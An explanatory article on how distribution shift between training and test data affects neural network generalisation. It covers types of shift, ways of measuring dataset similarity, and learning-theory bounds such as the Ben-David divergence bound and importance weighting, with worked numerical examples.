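# How similarity between training and test data affects neural network generalisation

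## The claim and the terms needed to state it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on a collection of examples, compares its outputs with the correct answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch. The goal is good performance on examples outside that collection, which researchers call generalisation. Networks generalise better to some examples than to others. A network that tells cats from dogs in photographs may do badly on cartoons of them, and a spam filter may miss messages that spammers write to get round it. The common summary is that a network performs best on data that resembles its training data.

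That sentence is loose enough to be close to a truism on one reading and probably false on another, so it needs some definitions.

### Expected error and the held-out test set

Let *x* stand for an input, such as an image or a sentence, and *y* for its correct label. A distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) fixes how probable each combination of input and label is. The training distribution is the one that the training examples come from, and the test distribution is the one that the test examples come from. Data from the training distribution is in-distribution; data from any other is out-of-distribution. Distribution shift means any difference between the two distributions. (All of this concerns the process that produces the data. Two random samples from one distribution will usually contain different photographs, and there is still no shift between them.)

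The expected error of a classifier *f* under *P* is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a fresh example from *P*:

err_P(*f*) = Pr[ *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* ], with (*x*, *y*) from *P*.

Accuracy is one minus the expected error. Computing the expected error directly would take every example the distribution could produce, so people estimate it from a sample. The training set is the wrong sample to use because, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a program that merely stores the training examples and looks up their labels makes no errors on them but has to guess on everything else. People therefore set some examples aside before training and count the errors on those.

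This held-out test set works because, for a fixed classifier, each test example is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability err_P(*f*). If the examples come independently from *P*, the fraction of wrong answers among *n* of them has mean err_P(*f*) and standard deviation at most √(0.25/*n*). One standard deviation is therefore at most one percentage point with 2,500 examples, and two standard deviations are at most one point with 10,000. *Dive into Deep Learning* also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for finite samples, to get a more cautious figure of about 15,000 examples for 95% confidence that the true error is no more than one point below the measured error. These figures do not depend on the size of the network or how training went.

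The claim does assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence is easy to violate. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), twenty adjacent stretches of one person's brain recording do not count as twenty examples of unseen people. The classifier must also be independent of the test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if a developer tries many models on the same test set and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that model's test error will understate its true error, sometimes substantially.

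The failure that matters most here is in the other half of the assumption. Suppose the training data and the held-out data come from *P*, and the classifier then goes to work on data from a different distribution *Q*. The held-out estimate is still a perfectly good estimate, but of err_P(*f*). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

err_Q(*f*) = err_P(*f*) + Δ(*f*),

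where Δ is the price of changing distributions. Since Δ is by definition whatever makes the two sides equal, the equation is always true and, taken alone, predicts nothing. It does make plain that a larger test set from *P* sharpens the first term and leaves the second untouched. Nor does it fix the size of Δ, or even its sign. In the worst case, which *Dive into Deep Learning* describes, the images stay exactly the same and all the labels flip, so that every "cat" is now a "dog". No amount of data from *P* could warn anyone of that.

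The term "the training distribution" can be ambiguous for modern language models, because they usually have more than one. Pretraining is a long first phase in which the network learns a general task, such as predicting missing or upcoming words, from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase of further training on narrower data for a particular task or behaviour. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) therefore distinguishes the pretraining, training and test distributions, and a shift can occur between any of them. For example, a medical question may be out-of-distribution for a model's fine-tuning data but typical of its pretraining data. Often nobody outside the developer can check for a shift, because the pretraining data is not public. The survey uses the category "assumed shift" for the many studies in which researchers assume a difference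 without verifying it.

As a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, that takes a trained network's activations as its input. The probe has its own training distribution, separate from the network's.

### Three ways for the distribution to change

The joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) factors in two ways. It equals *P*(*x*) *P*(*y* | *x*), the frequency of each input times the probability of each label given that input, and it also equals *P*(*y*) *P*(*x* | *y*), the frequency of each label times the probability of each input given that label. The standard kinds of shift change one factor and keep the other factor in the same product fixed.

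In covariate shift, the inputs change between training and test, but the rule relating inputs to labels stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of training on photographs of cats and dogs and testing on cartoons, where a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat. The shift can do harm even though the rule is unchanged, because training only pushes the network to match the rule on inputs that occur in the training data. Two networks that agree on every photograph can therefore disagree on half the cartoons.

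In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a disease may become rarer while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 85% if half of the patients are ill and 81% if a tenth are, even though it treats each group as before. Partly for this reason, evaluators of detectors often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix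 of positives and negatives, so pure label shift doesn't change it. But it also ignores the threshold at which a detector flags an example. If all the scores rise on new data, the ranking may stay perfect while a detector with a fixed threshold flags everything.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same input should get a different label. For example, names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a translation system that picks the right word in one region will pick the wrong one in another. The survey of language research notes that "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

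Researchers agree more on the ideas than on the names for them. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects contradictory definitions of covariate shift and calls label shift "prior probability shift". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" for what most others call concept shift. The kinds of shift can also overlap in practice, and data alone cannot always separate them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that one can compare the relation of label to input only on inputs common to both distributions. Photographs and cartoons share hardly any inputs, so no measurement on the two datasets would establish that the same rule for labelling cats applies to both. People know that it does from what they know about cats.

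### The same model at 91.5% and at 77.5%

Suppose inputs come in two types, A and B, and a classifier labels 95% of type A correctly and 60% of type B. In the training distribution 90% of inputs are of type A. A held-out test set with the same mix will show an accuracy of about

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

The classifier then goes into use somewhere the two types are equally common, and its accuracy there is

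0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

The model still gives the same answer to every input, and only the weights in the average have changed. The first figure was also sound. On 10,000 test examples its standard deviation would be about 0.28 points, so a fall of 14 points is about fifty times the sampling noise. A bigger test set would have given a more precise figure, but still for the wrong mix.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits any such change in average loss into two parts. The first is the change due to the inputs, found by keeping the old error rate for each kind of input and averaging over the new inputs instead of the old ones. The second is the change due to the relation between label and input, found by averaging the change in error rate for each kind of input over the new inputs. Here the error rates are 5% on A and 40% on B both before and after, so the second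 part is zero and the first accounts for the whole rise in error from 8.5% to 22.5%.

Type B's share grew by 40 percentage points, and the classifier is 35 points less accurate on B than on A, so accuracy fell by 0.4 × 35 = 14 points. The size of a shift alone therefore does not determine how much accuracy falls. If the classifier had been equally accurate on both types, changing the mix would not have affected overall accuracy. If the new setting had contained only type A, which is also a distribution shift, accuracy would have risen to 95%.

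Real datasets show the same structure. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes training and test data as mixtures of the same set of domains with different weights. A domain is a set of data with a common source or style, such as one hospital or one region. One of the paper's models, which identifies land use from satellite images, is right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on the share of images from each region. The paper uses "subpopulation shift" for cases where every test domain also occurs in training, as A and B do. It reserves "domain generalisation" for test domains that are absent from training. If the test data include a third type of input, C, the accuracy on C cannot be calculated by reweighting 95% and 60%.

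### Three readings of the claim

The example doesn't show why the classifier does worse on type B. B is rare in the training data, so perhaps the network had too few examples to learn from. Or perhaps B is hard because the images are blurred, and a network trained only on B would also get 60% on it. Either explanation is consistent with the 14-point fall. People who say that networks do best on familiar data tend to confuse two claims: that networks are less accurate on unfamiliar data, and that they are less accurate because the data is unfamiliar.

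The weakest claim is that similarity *predicts* accuracy. Similarity can be measured in several ways, and accuracy tends to fall as test examples, or whole test sets, become less similar to the training data. A correlation is enough to support this claim. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports one for networks that write short programs. On test sets deliberately shifted away from the training data, the problems the networks solved were significantly closer to their nearest training example than the problems they failed. On a test set where every problem was close to the training data, solved and failed problems hardly differed in distance. These results are decent evidence that similarity predicts accuracy under shift, and they suggest that it predicts little when all the test data is close to the training data. They don't show whether distance caused the failures, since the distant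 problems may also have been more difficult.

A correlation between similarity and accuracy is enough for someone who only wants to know when to distrust a classifier, at least for as long as the correlation holds. Trying to improve the classifier by collecting more data like the test data relies on the stronger claim that similarity *causes* accuracy. To test that claim, one keeps the test set fixed, changes how much of the training data resembles it, retrains, and measures accuracy again. The total amount of training data should stay the same, because otherwise the change in quantity could also explain the result. In the example, one would train on an equal mix of A and B. If accuracy on B rises from 60% to 85%, the scarcity of B in the original training data caused most of the errors on B, whereas if it stays at 60%, B is harder to classify in itself.

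The strongest claim is that dissimilarity makes failure inevitable. Because this claim is universal, even a thousand failures would not establish it, but one clear success on genuinely dissimilar data would refute it. Few researchers assert it outright. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) comes close, with the thesis that a model generalises outside its training distribution "only when" it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This thesis allows models that meet the criterion to succeed. The paper adds that the criterion is not about accuracy, so a high score on unfamiliar data would not count against the thesis without an independent way to check what the model had computed.

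Theory supports the strongest claim less than it may seem to. Zhao proves that if some inputs never occur in training and their labels could be anything, no method that learns from the training data alone can guarantee low error on them. This does not mean that such methods are certain to fail, and the assumption that the labels could be anything does not hold in most cases of practical interest.

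An experiment in particle physics shows that generalisation can depend on the model as well as the data. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026), networks learned to distinguish the sprays of particles produced by W bosons from those produced by gluons, and were then tested on distinguishing top quarks from gluons, a markedly different signal. An ordinary network scored an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, because it ranked gluons above top quarks more often than the reverse. A second network, whose training included a mild pressure towards simpler functions, did better on the same test. Both networks had the same training and test data, so the distance between the two sets cannot by itself explain the difference in their scores.

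The choice of test sets also affects what can be concluded from the results. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in their benchmark only if the shift substantially reduced accuracy. They listed separately several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including changes of location in images for self-driving cars. Their ten datasets are therefore good evidence of how large the drop can be, but not of how often one occurs. It is also hard to extrapolate from success on a single test set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' scores on several out-of-distribution test sets over the course of fine-tuning. After adjusting for in-distribution performance, the scores were positively correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively correlated for others.

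## How similarity between training and test data is measured

Researchers measure the similarity between training and test data in several ways. Some measures compare two whole distributions, while others score each test example by how close it is to the training data. No measure captures every kind of similarity, so researchers may find no effect on generalisation because they measured the wrong kind.

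### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs *S*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *S* of | *P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*) |.

The total variation distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. In the earlier example, type A makes up 90% of the training distribution and 50% of the test distribution, while type B makes up 10% and 50%, so the gap is 0.4 for each type. If inputs of each type have the same distribution in training and test, no other set of inputs has a larger gap, so the total variation distance is 0.4. Lecture notes by Tian (2024) use this definition. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) multiplies the same expression by 2 to define its "variation divergence", which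 is 0.8 in this example.

Total variation is convenient in proofs, and some bounds on test error contain it, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples from arbitrary distributions do not give an accurate estimate of it. For example, two samples of 1,000 photographs from the same distribution probably have no photographs in common. If they have none, and *S* is the set of photographs in the first sample, then *S* contains all of the first sample and none of the second. A naive estimate of the distance is therefore 1, although the true distance is 0. The A/B calculation avoided this problem only because there were two types of input with known frequencies.

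Total variation also does not reflect how different the inputs are. If a new camera makes every photograph slightly brighter, and the old camera could not have produced any of the brighter versions, the distance is 1, the same as if all the photographs were replaced with cartoons.

Wasserstein distance does reflect the difference. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. The slightly brighter photographs are close to the originals, and the cartoons are further away. In the A/B example, 40% of the probability has to move from type A to type B, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 times the distance between the types. Someone has to choose how to measure the distance between inputs first. With a pixel-by-pixel comparison, moving a whole photograph slightly to the left may count as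 a bigger change than turning the cat in it into a small dog. Estimates also need many samples to become accurate when the inputs have many dimensions, as images do.

### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

A more practical method is to train a classifier to find the difference. One labels every training input 0 and every test input 1, trains a classifier to predict this label, and counts its errors on inputs held out for the purpose. Such a model is a domain classifier. It doesn't need the labels of the original task, so unlabelled test data is enough. If its error rate is *e*, the distance, which researchers call the proxy A-distance, is

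2(1 − 2*e*).

A classifier that can only guess has *e* = 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error rate of 0.05 gives 1.8, and a perfect classifier gives 2. In the A/B example, the best rule is to guess "training" for type A and "test" for type B. This is wrong on 10% of the training inputs and 50% of the test inputs, so *e* is 0.3 and the distance is 0.8. That is twice the total variation distance, as it always is for the best possible domain classifier. A real classifier can exceed this value only through sampling noise, and its value may be much lower. A high distance is therefore good evidence that the datasets differ, but a low one may only mean that the classifier was too weak to find the difference.

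In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) pool the two datasets, split the pool at random into halves, train a range of linear classifiers on one half, measure the error of each on the other half, and put the lowest error, *e*, into the formula. Picking the lowest of several errors makes *e* a little too small, just as picking the best of many models on one test set makes that model's error look too small, so the distance comes out a little too large. The formula also assumes that the two datasets count equally. If 90% of the pool were training data, a classifier that always guessed "training" would have an error rate of 0.1, giving a distance of 1.6, without having learned any difference between the datasets.

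Measured similarity depends on how the inputs are represented. Ganin and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones in one product category (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen appliances) and tested them on another. An ordinary network given word counts averaged 76.1% accuracy over the twelve pairs of categories. With a richer representation, which a separate model had learned by reconstructing corrupted reviews, the average rose to 80.3%. Yet the proxy A-distance between categories was greater in the richer representation than in the word counts. The researchers acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory behind the measure. The size of the richer representation may partly explain the increase, since it had 30,000 numbers per review instead of 5,000, and they note that longer representations tend to make the domain classifier's job easier.

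The paper's own method trains a network so that a domain classifier cannot use its activations to tell the categories apart. This lowered the distance, as intended, but average accuracy hardly changed on the word counts, from 76.1% to 76.3%, and rose from 80.3% to 81.3% on the richer representation. The distance is therefore relevant to transfer, but it poorly predicts how much transfer to expect.

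A domain classifier can use any difference between the training and test data, including ones irrelevant to the task. It can separate book reviews from kitchen appliance reviews largely by words such as "chapter" and "blender", even though "excellent" is praise in both. Similarly, a small watermark on every test image could raise the distance to 2 without making the cats and dogs harder to recognise.

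A domain classifier can also score single examples. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) uses one to find the region where two datasets overlap. Computing each dataset's density would be ideal but is difficult when inputs have many dimensions, so the paper instead uses the classifier's probability that a test example came from the test set. If the classifier labels a test example as training data, the example probably lies in the overlap. This only works if the classifier is reasonably accurate, because a bad one makes everything look like overlap.

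### Nearest neighbours in an embedding space

It is often more natural to look for the training example most like a given test example. Raw pixels or letters are a bad basis for the comparison, so researchers usually compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes for an input and that serves as a summary of it. The usual score for two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

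cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. The nearest-neighbour similarity of a test example is the highest cosine similarity between it and any training example.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) use this measure in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* to decide which images to remove before retraining CLIP, a network that learns from captioned images. They compute the embeddings with an existing CLIP model. For ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of about 51,000 sketches, they search for neighbours in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned web images. Sketches with a duplicate in LAION-400M score close to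 1, and those with no similar counterpart score about 0.38.

One way to measure how similar a training set is to a test set is to find the most similar training example for each test example and average these similarities. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, do this with CLIP embeddings for networks that reconstruct medical scans from incomplete measurements. Networks trained on sets with a higher average similarity tend to reconstruct the test scans better.

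Nearest-neighbour similarity uses only the single closest neighbour, so it does not show how many others are nearby. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cut down a large web collection until, by this measure, it was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. ImageNet is a standard training set made up mostly of photographs. The reduced collection still had 8.9 million images with similarity just below the cut-off, while ImageNet had 131,000. A network might well learn more from the 8.9 million images than from the 131,000.

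An embedding contains only what its network learned to represent. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so its embeddings may omit details that captions rarely mention, such as a faint pattern of scanner noise. If the network under test relies on such a detail, two images can have almost identical CLIP embeddings but quite different representations in that network. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked their measure by recomputing similarities between ImageNet and six test sets with a larger CLIP model. The correlation between the original and recomputed similarities ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test set. This suggests that the measure does not depend heavily on which CLIP model is used, but both models learned from images and captions, so they could both miss the same details. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that they removed every highly similar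 image.

### Word sequences and perplexity

For text, one can search the training data directly. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, take every run of six consecutive tokens in a statement (a token is a word or a piece of one), count how often each run occurs in the training corpus, average the counts and take the logarithm:

log [ (1/*m*) Σ *c*(*g*ᵢ) ],

where *m* is the number of runs and *c*(*g*ᵢ) is the count of the *i*-th. A high value means that the corpus contains much of the statement's exact wording. One stock phrase can dominate the average, however. A statement with three runs that each occur 1,000 times gets the same score as a statement with one run that occurs 3,000 times and two that never occur.

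Counting needs access to the corpus, and most developers of language models don't release theirs. The usual substitute is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁) ].

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity can substitute for a direct measure of similarity to the training data because a model that has learned its training corpus well should give high probability to text like that corpus. Haller and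 colleagues report a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and the log-average count for a model whose corpus is public, so the substitute is fair but far from exact.

Perplexity also varies for reasons that have little to do with how well the training data covers a subject, such as the length of the text. Dividing by *N* prevents length alone from raising perplexity, but the first tokens of a text are hard to predict because little comes before them, and they have more weight in a short text. If the first token has probability 0.001 and every later one has 0.25, the perplexity is about 12 for a text of five tokens and about 4.5 for one of fifty.

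Haller and colleagues inserted typing errors and stray punctuation into simple factual statements, which raised their perplexity. In one sense that is correct, since misspelt statements are rarer in the corpus. But a misspelt statement about a famous city and a clean statement about an obscure one can have the same perplexity, so perplexity alone can't be used to distinguish unfamiliar spelling from an unfamiliar subject. Translating the statements into French and Spanish changed nearly every word but did not measurably raise perplexity, presumably because the model had been trained on plenty of text in both languages.

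(There is a further complication with chat models. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities, so the perplexity that a fine-tuned model gives to a text no longer reflects the pretraining corpus alone.)

### Cases where the measures disagree

Sentence embeddings and counts of shared word runs can give different results for the same text. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" and "In 1911 the chemistry Nobel went to Marie Curie" have the same meaning, so a good sentence embedding should place them close together. But they share no run of six words, so a count of six-word runs would show no overlap between the second sentence and a corpus that contained the first a thousand times and nothing else about Curie. The embedding is the better guide to whether a model will cope with the paraphrase if the model has learned the fact, while the count is better if it has learned only the string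 of words.

The same difficulty arises with images. A sketch of a dog is similar to a photograph of a dog in content but not in style. A domain classifier trained on sketches and photographs would easily separate the two, whatever animal they showed. The distance between two embeddings combines content and style into one number. The sketch may therefore be closer to the photograph of a dog or to a sketch of a cat, depending on how much weight the embedding gives to content and to style, and nobody chose those weights for measuring similarity between training and test data.

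Measures for whole distributions can also disagree with measures for single examples. Suppose a training set has a million photographs and 1,000 varied sketches, and the test set is all sketches. Sketches make up only about 0.1% of the training data, so total variation is about 0.999, and the distance estimated with a good domain classifier would be near 2. But most test sketches may have a close neighbour among the 1,000 training sketches. Adding more photographs would increase total variation further, but it couldn't lower any test sketch's nearest-neighbour similarity. If a network can learn what it needs from 1,000 sketches, nearest-neighbour similarity is likely to be more informative.

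All of these measures compare inputs, not labels. Ben-David and colleagues define a domain more strictly than usual, as a distribution over inputs together with a rule for labelling them, so a distance between inputs leaves out the labelling rule. In the earlier worst case of flipped labels, every measure above would indicate perfect similarity.

Even when the labelling rule stays fixed, two very similar inputs can need different labels. Similarity measures can miss this difference, which is a problem when a classifier is meant to tell true statements from false ones. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" is false, but it shares four of its five six-word runs with the true sentence, which ends in "1911". Perplexity has the same limitation. When Haller and colleagues negated their statements, making true ones false and false ones true, average perplexity stayed about the same.

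### Duplicated examples and a shared domain

Training data can resemble test data by containing copies of the test items or by containing other items of the same kind. A lookup program can succeed on copies, so success on them is no evidence of generalisation. Success on a new sketch after training on other sketches requires some generalisation, though less than success after training on photographs alone.

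Near-duplicates are fairly easy to count. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat a test image as duplicated if a training image lies within 0.05 of it in CLIP's embedding space, a threshold that allows for small shifts and crops. By this measure, 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) have a duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 18 have one in ImageNet's training set. The reverse is true of ImageNet's own validation set, which people usually treat as a clean in-distribution test. Of its 50,000 images, 1,336 (2.7%) have a duplicate in ImageNet's training set and 70 have one in LAION-400M.

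On these figures, duplicated sketches could inflate a model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by at most about three percentage points, even if the model had memorised all of them and would otherwise have got them all wrong. Copying alone therefore can't explain larger differences between models. This limit depends on the threshold and on whether the embedding detects all the copies. In text, exact matching of long word sequences finds verbatim copies of a test question but misses reworded or translated ones.

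Removing a whole domain from the training data is much harder than removing duplicates. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images that were closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, this might remove other sketches of dogs, but sketches of other animals and objects stayed in. They explain that removing all sketches would require a domain classifier with almost no errors. If 2 million of 200 million images were sketches, a classifier that found 99% of them would leave 20,000 behind. One would also have to decide whether a tattoo counts as a sketch, or a small drawing on a mug in an otherwise ordinary photograph. It is even less clear that there is a separate domain to remove for some other test sets, such as one that consists of photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong.

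## What learning theory guarantees when the two distributions differ

A measured distance between training and test data is more useful if it can be used to calculate a limit on how far accuracy can fall. Several theorems in learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from samples, provide such a limit. All of them need assumptions about how inputs relate to labels, and those assumptions are usually harder to check than the distance is to measure.

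### The limit from total variation

Suppose that one fixed rule *g* gives the correct label of every input, in training and in test alike. Take any classifier *f* and let *E* be the set of inputs that it gets wrong, so that *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *E*. The error of *f* under *P* is the probability that an input from *P* falls in *E*, and the same goes for *Q*. Therefore

| err_Q(*f*) − err_P(*f*) | = | *Q*(*E*) − *P*(*E*) | ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*),

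because the total variation distance is the largest gap for any set of inputs, and *E* is one such set.

In the A/B example the total variation distance is 0.4, so accuracy can change by at most 40 points. It could have fallen from 91.5% to 51.5%, but it fell by only 14 points, to 77.5%. A 40-point fall would need a classifier that is right on all of type A and wrong on all of type B. The classifier in the example makes some errors on type A and gets 60% of type B right, so moving probability from A to B lowers its accuracy by much less.

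If the labelling rule also changes, the limit on test error needs another term, the probability that the old and new rules give different labels. Ben-David and colleagues include this term in their first theorem. However, they count the total variation distance twice, while Tian counts it once, so their limit would allow a change of 80 points here.

The limit is often useless. In the earlier example of slightly brighter photographs, the total variation distance is 1, so the theorem allows accuracy to change by 100 percentage points. Ben-David and colleagues trace this to the definition of total variation distance, which takes the maximum over every set of inputs. Most of those sets don't match the errors of any classifier that a learner would produce.

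### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Their second theorem considers only a particular class *H* of classifiers, such as all the functions that one network can compute with different parameter values. It replaces total variation with a distance that depends on *H*. For two classifiers *f* and *f*′ in the class, one can ask how often they disagree on inputs from *P* and how often on inputs from *Q*. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair in the class:

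d_HΔH(*P*, *Q*) = 2 max over *f*, *f*′ in *H* of | Pr_P[*f* ≠ *f*′] − Pr_Q[*f* ≠ *f*′] |.

The theorem also needs a measure of whether a single classifier could do both jobs. Let *f*\* be the classifier in *H* with the smallest sum of errors on the two distributions, and let λ be that sum:

λ = err_P(*f*\*) + err_Q(*f*\*).

The bound then holds for every classifier *f* in the class:

err_Q(*f*) ≤ err_P(*f*) + ½ d_HΔH(*P*, *Q*) + λ.

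The proof takes three steps.

1. If *f* gets a test input wrong, then either *f* disagrees with *f*\* on it or *f*\* gets it wrong too. So err_Q(*f*) ≤ Pr_Q[*f* ≠ *f*\*] + err_Q(*f*\*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, *f* and *f*\* cannot disagree much more often on test inputs than on training inputs. So Pr_Q[*f* ≠ *f*\*] ≤ Pr_P[*f* ≠ *f*\*] + ½ d_HΔH(*P*, *Q*).
3. If *f* and *f*\* disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong about it. So Pr_P[*f* ≠ *f*\*] ≤ err_P(*f*) + err_P(*f*\*).

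Putting the second and third lines into the first gives the bound, with the two errors of *f*\* adding up to λ.

The first term, err_P(*f*), is the ordinary in-distribution error. The second depends only on inputs, so it can be estimated from unlabelled data. It accounts for the possibility that *f* and *f*\* agree on nearly all the training inputs but disagree on the test inputs. The third term accounts for the possibility that no classifier in the class performs well on both distributions.

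Half the HΔH-divergence is never more than the total variation distance, because total variation is the largest difference in probability over all sets of inputs, while half the divergence is the largest difference over only the sets on which two classifiers in *H* disagree. It can be much smaller. Suppose the test images differ from the training images only by a watermark in one corner, and no classifier in *H* uses that corner. The total variation distance is then 1 and the divergence is 0. Non-overlapping inputs raise the divergence only if classifiers in *H* disagree about them.

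The theorem applies to predictions that are scored as either right or wrong. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the approach to arbitrary ways of scoring predictions, using a measure of the distance between the two distributions called the discrepancy distance. The extended version can be used for tasks such as predicting a price, where some errors are bigger than others.

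### Flipped labels and disjoint inputs

Two extreme cases show how differently the divergence and λ behave. The first is the earlier worst case of identical inputs and flipped labels. The divergence is 0 because any two classifiers disagree equally often on both distributions. A classifier with error *e* on the training distribution has error 1 − *e* on the test distribution, so every classifier's two errors add up to 1 and λ is 1. The bound then allows any test error, and a classifier that is perfect on the training distribution gets every test example wrong.

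For the second case, suppose that every book review contains "chapter", every kitchen review contains "blender", and no review contains both words. In both categories, a review is favourable exactly when it contains "excellent". The two sets of inputs are disjoint, so the total variation distance is 1. But the "excellent" rule makes no errors in either category, so λ is 0, and a learner that finds this rule in the book reviews will classify every kitchen review correctly.

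The bound may still allow 100% error here. If *H* contains a classifier that calls every review unfavourable and another that calls a review favourable only when it contains "blender", the two agree on all the book reviews and disagree on all the kitchen reviews, so half the divergence is 1. The bound is this loose because it must hold for every classifier in *H*, which may also include one that follows the rule about "excellent" except in reviews with "blender", where it does the reverse. That classifier makes no errors on book reviews and gets every kitchen review wrong, and nothing in the training data distinguishes it from the good rule. If *H* contained only classifiers that depend on "excellent" alone, and the word were equally common in both categories, the divergence would be 0 and the bound would guarantee perfect transfer.

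There is an asymmetry between the two terms. Since λ is the smallest sum of errors that any classifier in the class achieves, the two errors of *f* must add up to at least λ, so

err_Q(*f*) ≥ λ − err_P(*f*).

If λ is 0.6, a classifier in the class with 5% error on the training distribution has at least 55% error on the test distribution. A large λ therefore means that any classifier in the class that fits the training distribution well will have a high test error, whereas a large divergence only removes the guarantee that its test error will be low.

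Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the test distribution, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those labels would not need a classifier trained on another distribution. They assumed that λ was negligible for product reviews, which is reasonable because words of praise are mostly the same for all products. But this is a judgement about reviews, and they could not have calculated it from unlabelled data.

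Lowering the divergence can also raise λ. This is a risk for methods, such as the one by Ganin and colleagues, that make a network's activations look the same for two domains. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026) describe how this can happen in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*. If pneumonia is the more common condition at one hospital and an enlarged heart at another, making the two hospitals' activations look alike may make the two conditions look alike. No classifier using those activations could then tell the conditions apart. Their bound has further terms for differences in how labels depend on inputs and for how narrowly a classifier separates its classes, but it also contains a version of λ.

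### Weighting the training examples

When only the inputs change, it is sometimes possible to correct for the shift instead of merely limiting its effect. Give each input the weight

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are its probabilities (or densities) under the training and test distributions. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier gets *x* wrong. The weighted average of *r* over the training distribution equals its ordinary average over the test distribution, because *p*(*x*) cancels:

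Σ *p*(*x*) *w*(*x*) *r*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) *r*(*x*) = err_Q(*f*).

In the A/B example the weight is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for type A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for type B. The weighted error on held-out data from the training distribution is

0.9 × 5/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 2.5% + 20% = 22.5%,

which is exactly the test error. Anyone who knew the new mix of types could have predicted the fall to 77.5% accuracy without a single labelled example from the new setting.

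The weights also give an upper limit. If no weight is greater than *W*, the test error is at most *W* times the training-distribution error. Here that is 5 × 8.5% = 42.5%, slightly below the 48.5% limit from total variation. The difference is much greater for accurate classifiers. With an error of 1% on the training distribution, the weights limit test error to 5%, while total variation limits it only to 41%. So a shift that only makes rare inputs a few times more common can't greatly increase the error rate of a classifier that was nearly perfect on the training distribution.

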